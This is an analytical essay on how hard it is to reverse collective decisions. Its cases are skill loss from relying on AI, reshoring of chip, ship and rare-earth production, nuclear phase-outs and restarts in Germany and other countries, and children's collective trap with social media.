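The two models differ most in how people recover lost skill. In Lambiotte's model, people with no skill learn fastest. Park and colleagues assume that learning depends on existing skill, so someone with none learns about 25 times more slowly than someone halfway to being an expert. They conclude that a society that delegates a task for a decade might need centuries of practice to recover the skill.

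That assumption does not fit individuals, since beginners become competent pilots and doctors every year. It makes more sense for a society that has also lost its teachers, but even Fogbank took years to recover, not centuries. The evidence for the threshold is also thin. Park and colleagues estimate the rate of forgetting in each of four fields from a single result, and one of the four is the disputed Polish study. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis. GPT-4 had already reached it in March 2023, according to their comparison of test scores, so researchers should be able to test the prediction fairly soon.

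### Keeping skills in use

The simplest remedy is to require practice. Casner's team recommended more practice, in the air or in simulators, and Inside Science reported that some airlines were encouraging pilots to turn off the automation occasionally. The US aviation regulator has advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. *Flying the Needles* found a link between recent practice and accuracy, which suggests that this should help. However, airlines do not assign pilots to long-haul routes at random, so the link may partly reflect other differences between pilots.

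It is harder to say how much practice is enough. Park and colleagues report that doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves 92% more skill in their simulation, but the skill retained rises only from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is full skill. Keeping just over half of full skill required doing 40% of tasks without AI. The Polish doctors were already doing almost half of their colonoscopies without AI when their results fell. If AI did cause that fall, regular unaided work was not enough to prevent it, perhaps because the doctors had become less attentive rather than less able.

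Another approach is to design tools that keep people thinking. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than other students on an exam taken without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of direct answers showed no such loss. This is good evidence about learning a skill, but less direct evidence about keeping one already learned.

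Organisations can also keep a small team that works without AI. In 2007 the research organisation RAND, prompted partly by Britain's experience, estimated that keeping a core of American submarine designers employed through a gap in orders would cost less than rebuilding the workforce later. Lambiotte's model gives another reason to concentrate skill this way. In one set of simulations, 70% of people used AI and every population had the same average skill, but some populations returned to unaided work while others became fully reliant on AI, depending on who held the skill. Skill held by people who still worked without AI had about three times as much influence on the result as skill held by AI users, whose ability was fading.

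Periodic rebuilding can preserve a craft for centuries. Carpenters at the Ise shrine in Japan rebuild its main halls about every 20 years, so younger workers can learn from people who took part the last time. Starting in the 15th century, civil wars interrupted the rebuilding of the inner shrine for more than 120 years. It resumed in 1585, presumably because carpenters had kept building other shrines.

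The US Naval Academy restored training in celestial navigation in 2015, having dropped it in the late 1990s as satellite navigation took over. The navy had begun to worry that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. The academy could bring back basic instruction quickly because the method was in textbooks and other mariners still used it.

All of these measures have drawbacks while the automation is working well. If AI finds more tumours than a radiologist does, each scan that the radiologist reads alone for practice puts a patient at slightly greater risk. That risk becomes harder to justify as the system improves, so a hospital is most tempted to stop these practice readings when its staff rely on the system most. Radiologists can avoid the risk by practising on old scans with known diagnoses, but someone would still have to schedule the sessions, pay for the time and check the results.

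## Bringing offshored manufacturing back

When companies move an industry's production abroad, the knowledge usually survives. Nobody could tell American engineers how the original Fogbank had worked, but thousands of people in Taiwan make advanced chips every day. An American company can hire them, license their methods or invite their employer to build a factory. The main difficulty is therefore finding someone to pay (premise 4), though a new factory also needs suppliers and trained workers nearby (premise 3).

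### Why a closed factory stays closed

Suppose a plant costs $1 billion to build, has no resale value, and must return 10% a year. A firm will build it only if it expects a margin (revenue minus running costs) of at least $100 million a year. Once the plant is built, the owner cannot recover the $1 billion by closing it, so it is worth keeping open at any positive margin. A plant that earns $50 million a year will therefore stay open, although no firm would build a new one at that margin.

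Suppose the currency rises sharply, imports become cheap, and the owner closes the plant and scraps the machines. A few years later the currency falls back, and a plant could again earn $50 million a year. Nobody rebuilds it, because that is half the required return. A government that wanted the plant back would have to pay about $500 million of the construction cost or add $50 million a year to the plant's earnings.

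A mild shock would not have this effect. If the owner expected to lose $60 million a year for three years and then earn $50 million a year indefinitely, the losses would be worth about $149 million today and the later earnings about $376 million, so the plant would stay open. If the losses were $200 million a year, they would be worth about $497 million, and the owner would close the plant.

Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Persistent Trade Effects of Large Exchange Rate Shocks*, applied this reasoning to the strong dollar of the early 1980s, which drew foreign firms into the American market. In their model a firm pays N to enter a market and M in each later period to stay, and N is larger than M. If Y(E) is the firm's operating profit at exchange rate E, then

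Y(E at which it enters) − Y(E at which it leaves) = N − M

Between those two exchange rates, firms neither enter nor leave the market. A large enough swing in the currency can therefore bring in foreign competitors who remain after the swing ends. In one version of the model, the currency then settles at a permanently lower level, low enough to balance trade but not to win back the lost markets.

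Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 that uncertainty widens the gap between the price at which a firm should enter a market and the price at which it should leave. In his example, a firm's running cost is 1 and the interest on its entry cost is 0.1. By simple accounting, the firm should enter when the price rises above 1.1 and leave when it drops below 1. But if the price moves unpredictably by about 10% a year, the firm does best to enter only when the price reaches 1.47 and leave only when it falls to 0.77.

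There is reasonable evidence that a temporarily strong currency can have lasting effects on trade and manufacturing. Baldwin (1988), *Hysteresis in Import Prices*, found that the relationship between the dollar and import prices shifted in the 1980s, which is consistent with foreign firms entering the American market and staying. Campbell (2020), *Relative Prices and Hysteresis*, compared 360 American manufacturing sectors. When the dollar was strong, in the 1980s and again around 2000, the sectors more exposed to trade lost jobs and output, and the losses were surprisingly persistent. Competition from China was probably not the only cause of the later losses, because Canadian factories added jobs between 1998 and 2003, when Canada's currency was weak, and shed them after it rose. Campbell could not establish whether the American losses were permanent.

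### The industrial commons

The plant in the example could reopen if somebody paid for it. A real plant also needs toolmakers, parts suppliers and experienced workers, and these usually serve many firms at once. *Restoring American Competitiveness* (Pisano and Shih, 2009) calls these shared capabilities the industrial commons. Pisano and Shih had heard managers justify outsourcing by saying they could "always reverse course" if it went badly, which applies to business the claim that a decision can be revisited later. They replied that outsourcing also weakens other companies' suppliers, so a firm that tries to bring production back may find little of what it needs.

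In the late 1980s American personal computer makers began paying Asian contractors to assemble circuit boards. This seemed safe because the Americans kept the designs. But the contractors had thin margins and wanted better-paid work, so they began assembling whole computers, then managing parts suppliers, and finally doing much of the design. By 2009 Asian contractors designed and built nearly all Windows laptops.

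Each decision to move production abroad may have been sensible for the company that made it. MIT Technology Review's *Business Impact* compares the result to overfishing, as suppliers close or move, engineers learn other skills, and local colleges drop courses. Returning is hard for a similar reason. If a toolmaker needs ten customers to stay in business, the first manufacturer to come back will not find one, and would have to support a toolmaker that its rivals could later use.

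Pisano and Shih listed batteries for electric cars among the products the United States had already lost. South Korean and Japanese companies have since built large battery plants there, so a lost commons can return if foreign firms bring it. The plants still depended on foreign skill, much of it tacit. In September 2025 immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant under construction in Georgia, and the owners said the detentions would delay its opening by months.

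### Advanced chips

Most American chip companies now design chips and pay specialist manufacturers, mainly in Asia, to make them. The largest is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Intel kept making advanced processors in the United States, but mostly its own designs. In 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies and a tax credit for 25% of the cost of a chip plant. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. TSMC's award under the Act was $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans.

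TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in 2020 as a $12 billion project, and the plant reached volume production near the end of 2024 (EconoTimes, *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion*, 2026). The share of its chips that work is comparable to the share at TSMC's plants in Taiwan (City of Phoenix, *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*). By July 2026 the plant was contributing to profits (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). It supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026).

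TSMC (2022) planned to start production at its second Arizona plant in 2026, but later delayed it to 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that TSMC has brought the start forward from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner.

Arizona will remain a small part of TSMC's output for some years. The company expected its first two plants there to make just over 600,000 silicon wafers a year between them, compared with a worldwide capacity of about 17 million in 2024. The worldwide figure includes many older kinds of chip, so the comparison understates Arizona's share of advanced ones. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts the planned number of American chip and packaging plants at 12. But TSMC is building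 another 13 in Taiwan, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Its Taiwanese plants already make chips two generations ahead of those from Arizona.

In 2025 TSMC was still sending wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for cutting, testing and packaging, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*. TSMC plans to package chips in Arizona too. The most advanced machines for printing circuits come from one Dutch company, ASML, wherever the factory is.

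Analysts disagree about how much more it costs to make chips in Arizona than in Taiwan. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* estimates that processing a wafer costs less than 10% more in Arizona, because machines do most of the work and labour is under 2% of the total cost. Wccftech's *TSMC US expansion crushes chip margins* reports that, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, American production greatly reduces profits, mainly because of labour and equipment depreciation.

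TSMC's own forecasts suggest that the 10% figure leaves something out. The company expects its overseas plants to reduce its profit margin by two to three percentage points at first, and by three to four later. Its costs were about 32 cents per dollar of revenue in mid-2026, so if costs were 10% higher overseas and prices were the same, the margin on chips made there would fall by about three points. If those chips were a tenth of TSMC's sales, its overall margin would fall by only 0.3 points. The difference may come from new plants that are not yet full, or from less profitable chips made in Japan, so it does not prove TechInsights wrong about a mature plant in Arizona.

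The U.S. Department of Commerce attributes TSMC's latest $100 billion commitment to a trade deal with Taiwan. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thanked the government but said that the schedule would depend on the market. High demand for AI chips has probably made these plants much easier to justify than subsidies alone would have, and a government trying to bring back a less profitable industry can't count on similar demand.

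### Commercial ships

American yards built around 20 large merchant ships a year in the late 1970s, when the federal government paid up to half the cost of ships for foreign trade. The Reagan administration stopped funding new construction subsidies in 1981, and orders collapsed. In 2022 American yards had five large merchant ships on order, compared with 1,794 in China and 734 in South Korea.

The surviving yards depend on the Jones Act, a 1920 law that requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be built in America. The law guarantees them some customers, but too few to build many ships of the same design, which is how Asian yards keep costs down. In 2022 the shipping company Matson ordered three container ships from a Philadelphia yard for about $1 billion. Similar ships from an Asian yard would have cost perhaps a fifth as much. American yards also buy many of their designs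 and large engines from abroad.

The United States kept building warships throughout this period, so its shipbuilders kept their basic skills. Related work at Oak Ridge had made it fairly easy to restart plutonium-238 production, but building a few complex warships did much less to preserve the ability to build merchant ships cheaply.

Direct federal support for commercial yards has been small, with grants to small shipyards usually totaling around $20 million a year. Most of the new money is supposed to come from South Korea, which promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding in a 2025 trade deal. The Korean company Hanwha bought the Philadelphia yard for $100 million in 2024 and later announced a $5 billion plan to raise the yard's output from about one ship a year to as many as 20. In 2025 a Hanwha shipping company ordered a liquefied natural gas carrier from the yard, the first such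 order in the United States for almost 50 years, but Hanwha planned to do much of the construction in Korea.

### Rare earths and magnets

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. The Mountain Pass mine in California supplied much of the world until the 1980s. It closed in 2002 after wastewater leaks and years of cheap Chinese competition. General Motors helped invent the strongest type of magnet, but in 1995 it sold its magnet business to investors, including Chinese companies, who later moved production to China.

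The first attempt to revive the Mountain Pass rare earth mine shows why a temporary rise in prices may not bring an industry back. When China restricted rare earth exports in 2010, prices rose roughly tenfold. The American company Molycorp spent about $1.5 billion on reopening the mine and building a modern processing plant. Prices then fell, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Its successor, MP Materials, restarted the mine but for several years sent the ore concentrate to China for processing. Rare earths are chemically so similar that separating them takes hundreds of steps, and China had most of the plants and specialists.

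MP Materials resumed separation in California in 2023 and began making trial magnets in Texas in 2025. That July the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of its shares, lend it $150 million and guarantee it $110 a kilogram for its main product, neodymium-praseodymium, for ten years. The market price was then around $60. At that price, the guarantee would cost the government $150 million a year on sales of 3,000 tonnes. Unlike a construction grant, a price guarantee protects the owner from the kind of price fall that ruined Molycorp.

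The company produced about 1,300 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in 2024 and roughly twice as much in 2025. It plans to make 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year, but China already makes well over 200,000. According to the International Energy Agency, China made about 94% of the world's magnets of this type in 2024. The United States imported about 80% of the rare earth compounds and metals it used that year, and depended most heavily on China for dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets work at high temperatures. After China began requiring export licences for these in April 2025, Ford ran short of magnets and had to stop work at a Chicago car plant for a week.

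### Announcements, jobs and output

Announcements are a poor guide to how much manufacturing has returned. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona plant on December 4, 2026, Donald Trump said the company planned to invest $365 billion, but the company confirmed only $265 billion, according to The Phoenix Focal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026). Most of the $265 billion is for plants that have not been built yet.

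Announced jobs have also exceeded employment growth nationally. The Reshoring Initiative, which campaigns for manufacturing to return, counted nearly 900,000 jobs that companies announced through reshoring or foreign investment between 2022 and 2024. Total manufacturing employment rose by less than 250,000 over those three years, and part of that was recovery from the pandemic. Some announced jobs were years away, others were never created, and existing factories were cutting staff.

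Annual spending on American factory construction tripled from about $80 billion in early 2021 to about $240 billion in mid-2024, then declined. But manufacturing output in 2025 was still below its 2007 peak. Manufacturing employment fell in 2025, even though new tariffs had made imports more expensive. The tariffs also raised the price of imported parts and machinery, which many American factories need. At the start of 2026, manufacturing employed about 12.6 million people, compared with 17.3 million in 2000.

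A lasting recovery in output would not necessarily bring the jobs back. EconoTimes reports that the White House expects TSMC's $265 billion programme to create a little over 10,000 permanent direct jobs, or about one for every $26 million. A government could therefore restore the country's ability to make chips while doing very little for the towns that lost factories.

### Industries that countries built quickly

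South Korea had almost no experience of building large ships when Hyundai began work on a yard at Ulsan in 1972. The company bought designs from a Scottish shipbuilder, sent workers there for training, and built its first two oil tankers while it was still building the yard, completing the first in 1974. European banks lent much of the money for the project, and the Korean government guaranteed the loans and gave the industry cheap credit. When customers cancelled orders after the oil crisis, Hyundai used the unsold tankers to start its own shipping line. South Korea was the world's second-largest shipbuilder by the mid-1980s.

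Korean wages were far below those in Europe and Japan, so the new shipyards could expect to compete once their workers had learned to build ships. The United States can adopt Korean methods today, but it doesn't have the low wages that made Ulsan profitable.

Japan's recent experience suggests that manufacturing also returns faster where the industrial commons has survived. TSMC announced a plant at Kumamoto in late 2021 and began volume production there in December 2024, about three years later, while its first Arizona plant took about four and a half years. Japan had lost its lead in making chips but still had many suppliers of chemicals and equipment, and its government offered up to 476 billion yen (over $3 billion) towards the plant. However, the Kumamoto plant makes older and simpler chips, so Japan's suppliers explain only part of the difference.

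### Whether the work is worth bringing back

Many economists would object that most offshored work should stay abroad. If Bangladesh can sew shirts more cheaply, Americans get cheaper shirts and can do more productive work. Pisano and Shih accept part of this argument, since a country that never gave up any industry would still be mostly agricultural and probably poor. They worry about losing industries whose suppliers and skills support newer ones.

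Protecting jobs through tariffs can also be very expensive. Aaron Flaaen, Ali Hortaçsu and Felix Tintelnot estimated that the 2018 American tariffs on washing machines created about 1,800 jobs and cost consumers roughly $815,000 a year for each one. The workers who lost their jobs to imports had a real grievance, but paying them directly would have been far cheaper. If an industry stays abroad because bringing it back would be too expensive, that doesn't show that offshoring was a mistake nobody could correct.

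The objection is weaker for goods that a rival government could withhold, because the market price does not include that risk. Even then, a country may not need to bring the whole industry home. After China cut off rare earths to Japan in 2010, a Japanese state agency and a trading company put $250 million into Lynas, an Australian miner that was building a processing plant in Malaysia. Japan's dependence on Chinese rare earths fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade.

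## National exits from nuclear power and attempts to undo them

Several countries have closed nuclear power stations that still worked, and some of their governments now regret it. Restarting a station depends on how much of the plant and its workforce is left (premise 3) and on who will pay (premise 4), so closure can be harder to reverse, and therefore less cautious, than it may seem.

### How Germany left nuclear power

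In 2000, Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to phase out nuclear power, and parliament made the agreement law in 2002. The law banned new power reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, allowing a total working life of about 32 years. Owners that closed an old reactor early could transfer its unused allowance to a newer one. The utilities accepted these terms because they could recover most of what they had invested.

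Angela Merkel's conservative and liberal coalition extended the lives of Germany's reactors by an average of 12 years in 2010. A few months later, in March 2011, a tsunami caused three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan to melt down, and Merkel changed course within days. Eight reactors closed permanently that year. Three more closed at the end of 2021 and the last three in April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Before the accident, nuclear power supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity.

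Several things made Germany's exit possible. Consumers did not have to replace anything, because their appliances worked equally well on electricity from coal or wind. The country had spare coal and gas plants, power lines to its neighbours and fast-growing renewable energy. Only four companies ran the reactors, so the government could negotiate with all of them. The decision also had broad support after Fukushima, and 513 of the 600 members of parliament who voted in June 2011 backed it.

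The 2010 extension made the exit more expensive. In 2016 Germany's constitutional court ruled that the 2011 law was largely valid, but that the utilities deserved compensation for some unused allowances and for money they had spent expecting to run their reactors longer. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them €2.43 billion.

### What the German exit cost

*The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of the phase-out's cost to society, €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. Jarvis and colleagues used hourly data on power plants and a machine-learning model to estimate what each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity.

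In a 2019 working paper, Jarvis and colleagues gave a higher estimate of about $12 billion a year. More than 70% of that came from 1,100 extra deaths a year, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020). That works out to nearly $8 million per death, so the total depends heavily on how economists value a life. Electricity prices also rose, raising most producers' profits at consumers' expense, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*.

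Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated in 2019 that Germany could prevent about 16,000 deaths by 2035 if it closed coal plants instead of its remaining reactors. Jan Emblemsvåg argued in 2024 that Germany could have cut emissions much further, at half the cost, by keeping its reactors and building more. His result depends on how quickly and cheaply Germany could have built new reactors, and the latest French and Finnish reactors each started more than a decade late. Brigitte Knopf and colleagues found in 2014 that fuel and carbon prices would affect electricity prices much more than the exit would.

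Supporters of the exit argue that it removed the risk of a catastrophe, but even the lowest estimate of the exit's cost is 15 times the expected accident losses it avoided. This assumes that a severe accident in Germany would cost €200 billion. The world has had two accidents with very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or one per 10,000. At that rate, the ten reactors that Germany closed between 2011 and 2017 would have had a combined 0.1% chance of such an accident each year, so closing them avoided an expected loss of €200 million a year.

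However, two accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and an accident near a large German city could cost far more than €200 billion. People may also reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. The cost estimates also assume that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. The exit may have strengthened political support for renewables, in which case the estimates are too high. On the available evidence, the early closures probably did more harm than good, mainly because Germany closed reactors before coal plants.

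### Reactors that are still running

An exit is easiest to reverse before the reactors close. Sweden's parliament decided after a referendum in 1980 to end nuclear power by 2010. It dropped that date in 1997, and in 2010 it voted by 174 to 172 to let owners replace old reactors with new ones. By then the government had forced only two of the 12 reactors to close. The owners were allowed to keep the others running, but they shut four more by the end of 2020 because they expected to lose money from low electricity prices and heavy taxes on reactors.

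A 2003 Belgian law required all seven of the country's reactors to close by 2025. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest running until 2035, but their owner, Engie, wanted protection from the financial risk. The state took a half share in the two reactors, and Engie paid the state €15 billion to take over responsibility for the nuclear waste. Parliament repealed the exit law in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8. Two more reactors still closed that autumn, because Engie had spent years preparing to shut them and did not want to keep operating them.

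Spain may be the next country to reverse its nuclear exit. Its conservative parties won the general election on November 29, 2026, and Heatmap News expects pro-nuclear parties to lead the next government (*Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete*, 2026). Reactors supply about a fifth of Spain's electricity, and a 2019 plan would close the first of them in late 2027. A new government could stop the closures without rebuilding anything, though the owners have long complained about the taxes they pay.

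### Closed reactors that are still intact

Operators can restart a closed reactor if they have maintained it. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US government power company, shut its Browns Ferry 1 reactor in 1985 over safety concerns but kept the operating licence. In 2002 it decided to restart the reactor, which took five years and cost about $1.8 billion. Armenia closed the Metsamor plant in 1989, after an earthquake, and restarted one of its two reactors in 1995 because people had endured years of power cuts.

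The Palisades plant in Michigan was harder to bring back, because its owner had given up the right to run it. The plant closed in May 2022, and Holtec bought it to dismantle it but then decided to restart it. US regulators had no standard procedure for a restart, so they adapted existing rules, and they returned the plant to operating status only in August 2025. Inspectors had also found signs of damage in more than a thousand of the thin tubes that carry heat out of the reactor's cooling water. The federal government offered a loan of up to $1.52 billion, and Michigan gave $300 million.

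Constellation Energy is restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that closed in 2019 because it was losing money. The reactor was not damaged in the 1979 accident, which happened at the neighboring unit. Constellation expected the restart to cost $1.6 billion and went ahead after Microsoft agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. Demand from AI companies has made this reversal affordable, much as with the chip plants in Arizona.

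Japan has the most experience with restarts. It had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident and ran none of them for nearly two years from September 2013. By early 2026 it had restarted 15, while utilities had decided to scrap 21. The reactors kept their licences, but restarting each one required meeting stricter safety standards and getting the consent of local politicians, and courts stopped some of them again. The Onagawa 2 reactor restarted in October 2024, after more than 13 years offline and safety work that cost about 570 billion yen (nearly $4 billion). Many of its operators had never run a working reactor, so they trained on simulators and at other kinds of power plant.

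Taiwan closed its last reactor, Maanshan 2, on May 17, 2025, when its 40-year licence expired. Four days earlier, legislators had changed the law to allow licence extensions, but the state power company had not applied for one because government policy was to close the plant. In August, 74% of voters in a referendum supported a restart, but the "yes" vote fell short of the required quarter of the electorate. The government later accepted the company's assessment that a restart was feasible, subject to long safety inspections.

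### Germany's partly dismantled reactors

Germany's energy minister, Katherina Reiche, has called the country's nuclear exit "a huge mistake" (World Nuclear News' *German energy minister calls nuclear phase-out 'huge mistake'*). In March 2026 the chancellor, Friedrich Merz, agreed that it had been a strategic mistake but added, "The decision is irreversible" (Environment Africa Magazine's *Germany’s phase-out of nuclear energy irreversible, says Merz* (2026)). Premise 1 holds here, since Germany's leaders have noticed what they regard as a mistake, but they do not intend to reverse it.

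Part of the reason is political. Merz's conservatives favour nuclear power, but their coalition partners, the Social Democrats, oppose it. According to DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026), a majority for a return would need the votes of the far-right Alternative for Germany, and Merz has ruled out working with that party.

The physical obstacles to reversing the exit are also growing. Germany's last three reactors received their dismantling licences between April 2023 and September 2024, and all three are being dismantled, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026). In October the operator of the Isar plant in Bavaria was already considering future uses for the site, including nuclear fusion (ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026)).

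A restart would require several things besides replacing the missing parts:

- **Licences.** The reactors' right to generate electricity has expired, and the law forbids new licences. Parliament would have to change the law, and regulators would then have to judge designs from the 1970s and 1980s against current standards. Opponents could challenge each decision in court.
- **Staff.** Many operators have retired or moved to other jobs, and their replacements would need years of training on the particular type of reactor.
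- **Fuel.** The utilities stopped ordering fuel when they expected to close. Manufacturers make it to fit each reactor design, and a new order would probably take more than a year.

In June 2026 a group of former plant managers argued that Germany could still bring reactors back, and urged the government to stop the dismantling and change the law. They said the country still has enough expertise, partly because similar reactors operate in countries such as Spain and Switzerland. According to World Nuclear News, they relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and the pro-nuclear association Nuklearia, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could return. The study's timetable assumes that dismantling stops in January 2027.

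The study suggests that reactors could be running again within about four years, but Schneider (2026), in *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, objects that it concentrates on the state of the equipment and largely ignores the legal, social and economic obstacles. The managers themselves concede that the plants' owners have no interest in a restart under current rules. They think other investors would step in if the law changed, but nobody has tested this, and no country appears to have restarted a commercial reactor after dismantling had gone this far. Merz is therefore probably right that the exit will stand, but it is becoming irreversible partly because his government is letting the dismantling continue.

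### Italy starts again from nothing

In a referendum in November 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italian voters rejected laws that helped the government to build more nuclear reactors. Voters were not asked directly whether to close the existing ones, but the government took the result as a rejection of nuclear power and abandoned it. The last two plants closed in 1990. Silvio Berlusconi's government later planned new reactors to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity. But in a second referendum, three months after the Fukushima accident, 94% of voters rejected new reactors.

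Giorgia Meloni's government is trying again. The Senate gave final approval to an enabling law on September 23, 2026, by 81 votes to 51, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026). The law gives the government 12 months to write detailed rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). It does not authorise any reactors.

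On November 23 Italy's energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, promised to submit all of those rules within 10 to 15 days (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*). On December 2 he told parliament that officials were still finishing the main drafts and that talks with other ministries would begin that month, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reported. Italy must hold a general election by the end of 2027, so another government may have to carry out the plan.

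Several companies hope to open a small reactor in Italy by 2035, 45 years after the last plants closed. The industry estimates that a 300-megawatt unit would cost €3 billion to €6 billion, and Italy still has no permanent store for the waste from its old reactors. But public opinion has changed, and about 55% of Italians supported new types of nuclear plant in a June 2026 survey, ABC News reports. Italy also still uses nuclear power indirectly, because it imports a great deal of electricity from neighbours that have reactors.

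### What it costs to return from each stage

The further a plant is from working order, the more a return tends to cost:

| State of the plant | Example | Time needed | Approximate cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Two Belgian reactors | Little or no interruption | Up to €1,000 |
| Closed but intact | Browns Ferry 1 | 5 years of work | $1,700 |
| Closed but intact | Three Mile Island 1 | About 3 years of work, as planned | $1,900 |
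| Closed but intact, with much stricter safety rules | Onagawa 2 | 13 years | $4,600 |
| Partly dismantled | Germany's last reactors | About 4 years, according to supporters | Unknown |
| Gone | Italy | Until at least 2035 | €10,000 to €20,000 |

These figures exaggerate the advantage of keeping old reactors, because the Belgian extension lasts only ten years and a new reactor may run for sixty. Spread evenly over those years, the Belgian work costs up to €100 per kilowatt a year and the Italian reactor about €170 to €330. But the builder of a new reactor has to raise all the money, and pay interest on it, before selling any electricity. The cost of reopening a plant also depends on more than its physical condition, because regulators can raise their standards while it is closed, as they did with Onagawa.

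A decision to stop also creates path dependence, because restarting nuclear power costs more than keeping it running. Offshored factories stay closed for the same reason. The effect begins before any reactor closes. When Russia cut off most of its gas in 2022, Germany's last three reactors were due to shut at the end of the year. Their owners had ordered no fuel for 2023, and the plants had not undergone the major safety review due in 2019 because the law exempted reactors that were about to close. The government kept them running until April 2023 on the fuel they already had. A longer extension would have required new fuel and probably the missing review.

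After a nuclear plant closes, other people start to depend on its staying closed. At Philippsburg in south-west Germany, the operator demolished two cooling towers in 2020 to make room for equipment that will receive wind power from the north through a new power line. Reopening the plant would now require finding another place for the cooling towers or disrupting that line.

The difficulty of undoing an exit is not by itself a reason for a country to keep a dangerous technology. Continuing can also cause permanent harm, and some of the land around Fukushima is still closed to residents. A country that is unsure can stop using a plant without destroying it, but it must pay for maintenance, keep the licence valid and find related work for the staff, as Japan's utilities did at great expense. Supporters who describe a moratorium on a use of AI as temporary should likewise say what will keep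 a restart possible and who will pay for it.

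## Withdrawing smartphones and social media from children

Taking smartphones and social media away from children requires the users themselves to give something up, whereas Germany's exit from nuclear power required little of consumers. How much each child loses also depends on whether other children give them up too. This makes premise 4, that those who must act will bear the loss, hard to satisfy. Premise 1 is also in doubt because researchers still disagree about how much harm these products do.

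### The collective trap

Suppose all 30 children in a class use an app that leaves each of them 2 points worse off on a scale of well-being than if the app did not exist. A child who quits alone misses the jokes and the weekend plans, and ends up 8 points worse off than if the app did not exist. Quitting alone lowers a child's well-being by 6 points, although every child would gain 2 if the whole class quit. Each child therefore has good reason to keep the app, and a parent who sees how hard they resist losing it may conclude that they enjoy it.

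Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, compare two measures of what such a product is worth to a user. With the numbers above, they are:

value to the individual = (using it while others do) − (not using it while others do) = −2 − (−8) = 6

value of its existence = (using it while others do) − (nobody using it) = −2 − 0 = −2

People are trapped by a product when each of them gains from using it but they would be better off if it didn't exist. This can happen only if other people's use hurts those who abstain. A child outside the group chat is worse off than before the chat existed, whereas a company that ignored IPv6 only missed a benefit.

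### What students would pay for everyone to quit

In 2023 Bursztyn and colleagues ran online experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. To find the smallest payment each TikTok or Instagram user would accept for deactivating their account for four weeks, they asked the students to choose repeatedly between keeping the account and taking the money. A computer would then draw an offer, and a student selected for the study would receive it if it exceeded their minimum. Students could not gain by exaggerating their minimum, because a higher one only made them more likely to get nothing.

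Students first gave their price for quitting alone. They then gave a price assuming the researchers had also offered to pay all the other participating students at their university to quit. Finally, they chose between leaving all of these accounts active and deactivating every one, including their own.

| Average for users, over four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
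| Payment wanted for quitting when others have the same offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for all participants to quit | 60% | 46% |

Students who did not use TikTok would have paid even more for the others to quit, $65 on average. The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which are unlikely to make non-users feel left out. People put a positive value on the existence of map apps, so the students were not simply hostile to phones.

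Students still wanted nearly $40 to leave even when they expected most participants to leave. A mass exit might therefore not last unless somebody enforced it, because each person would be tempted to return. The students may also have been thinking of friends elsewhere who would still be online.

The experiment is good evidence that people can pay to keep a product they would rather nobody had, but much weaker evidence about how many people would do so. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. The participants were students, mostly women, with an average age of about 21. The researchers had promised a mass deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, so none took place, and the answers are predictions about something nobody had experienced.

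Four weeks is also a short time. Only 33% of the TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a joint break. Among the Instagram users, 57% preferred a world without Instagram, more than would pay for a joint break. The experiment did not measure health or survey anyone of school age.

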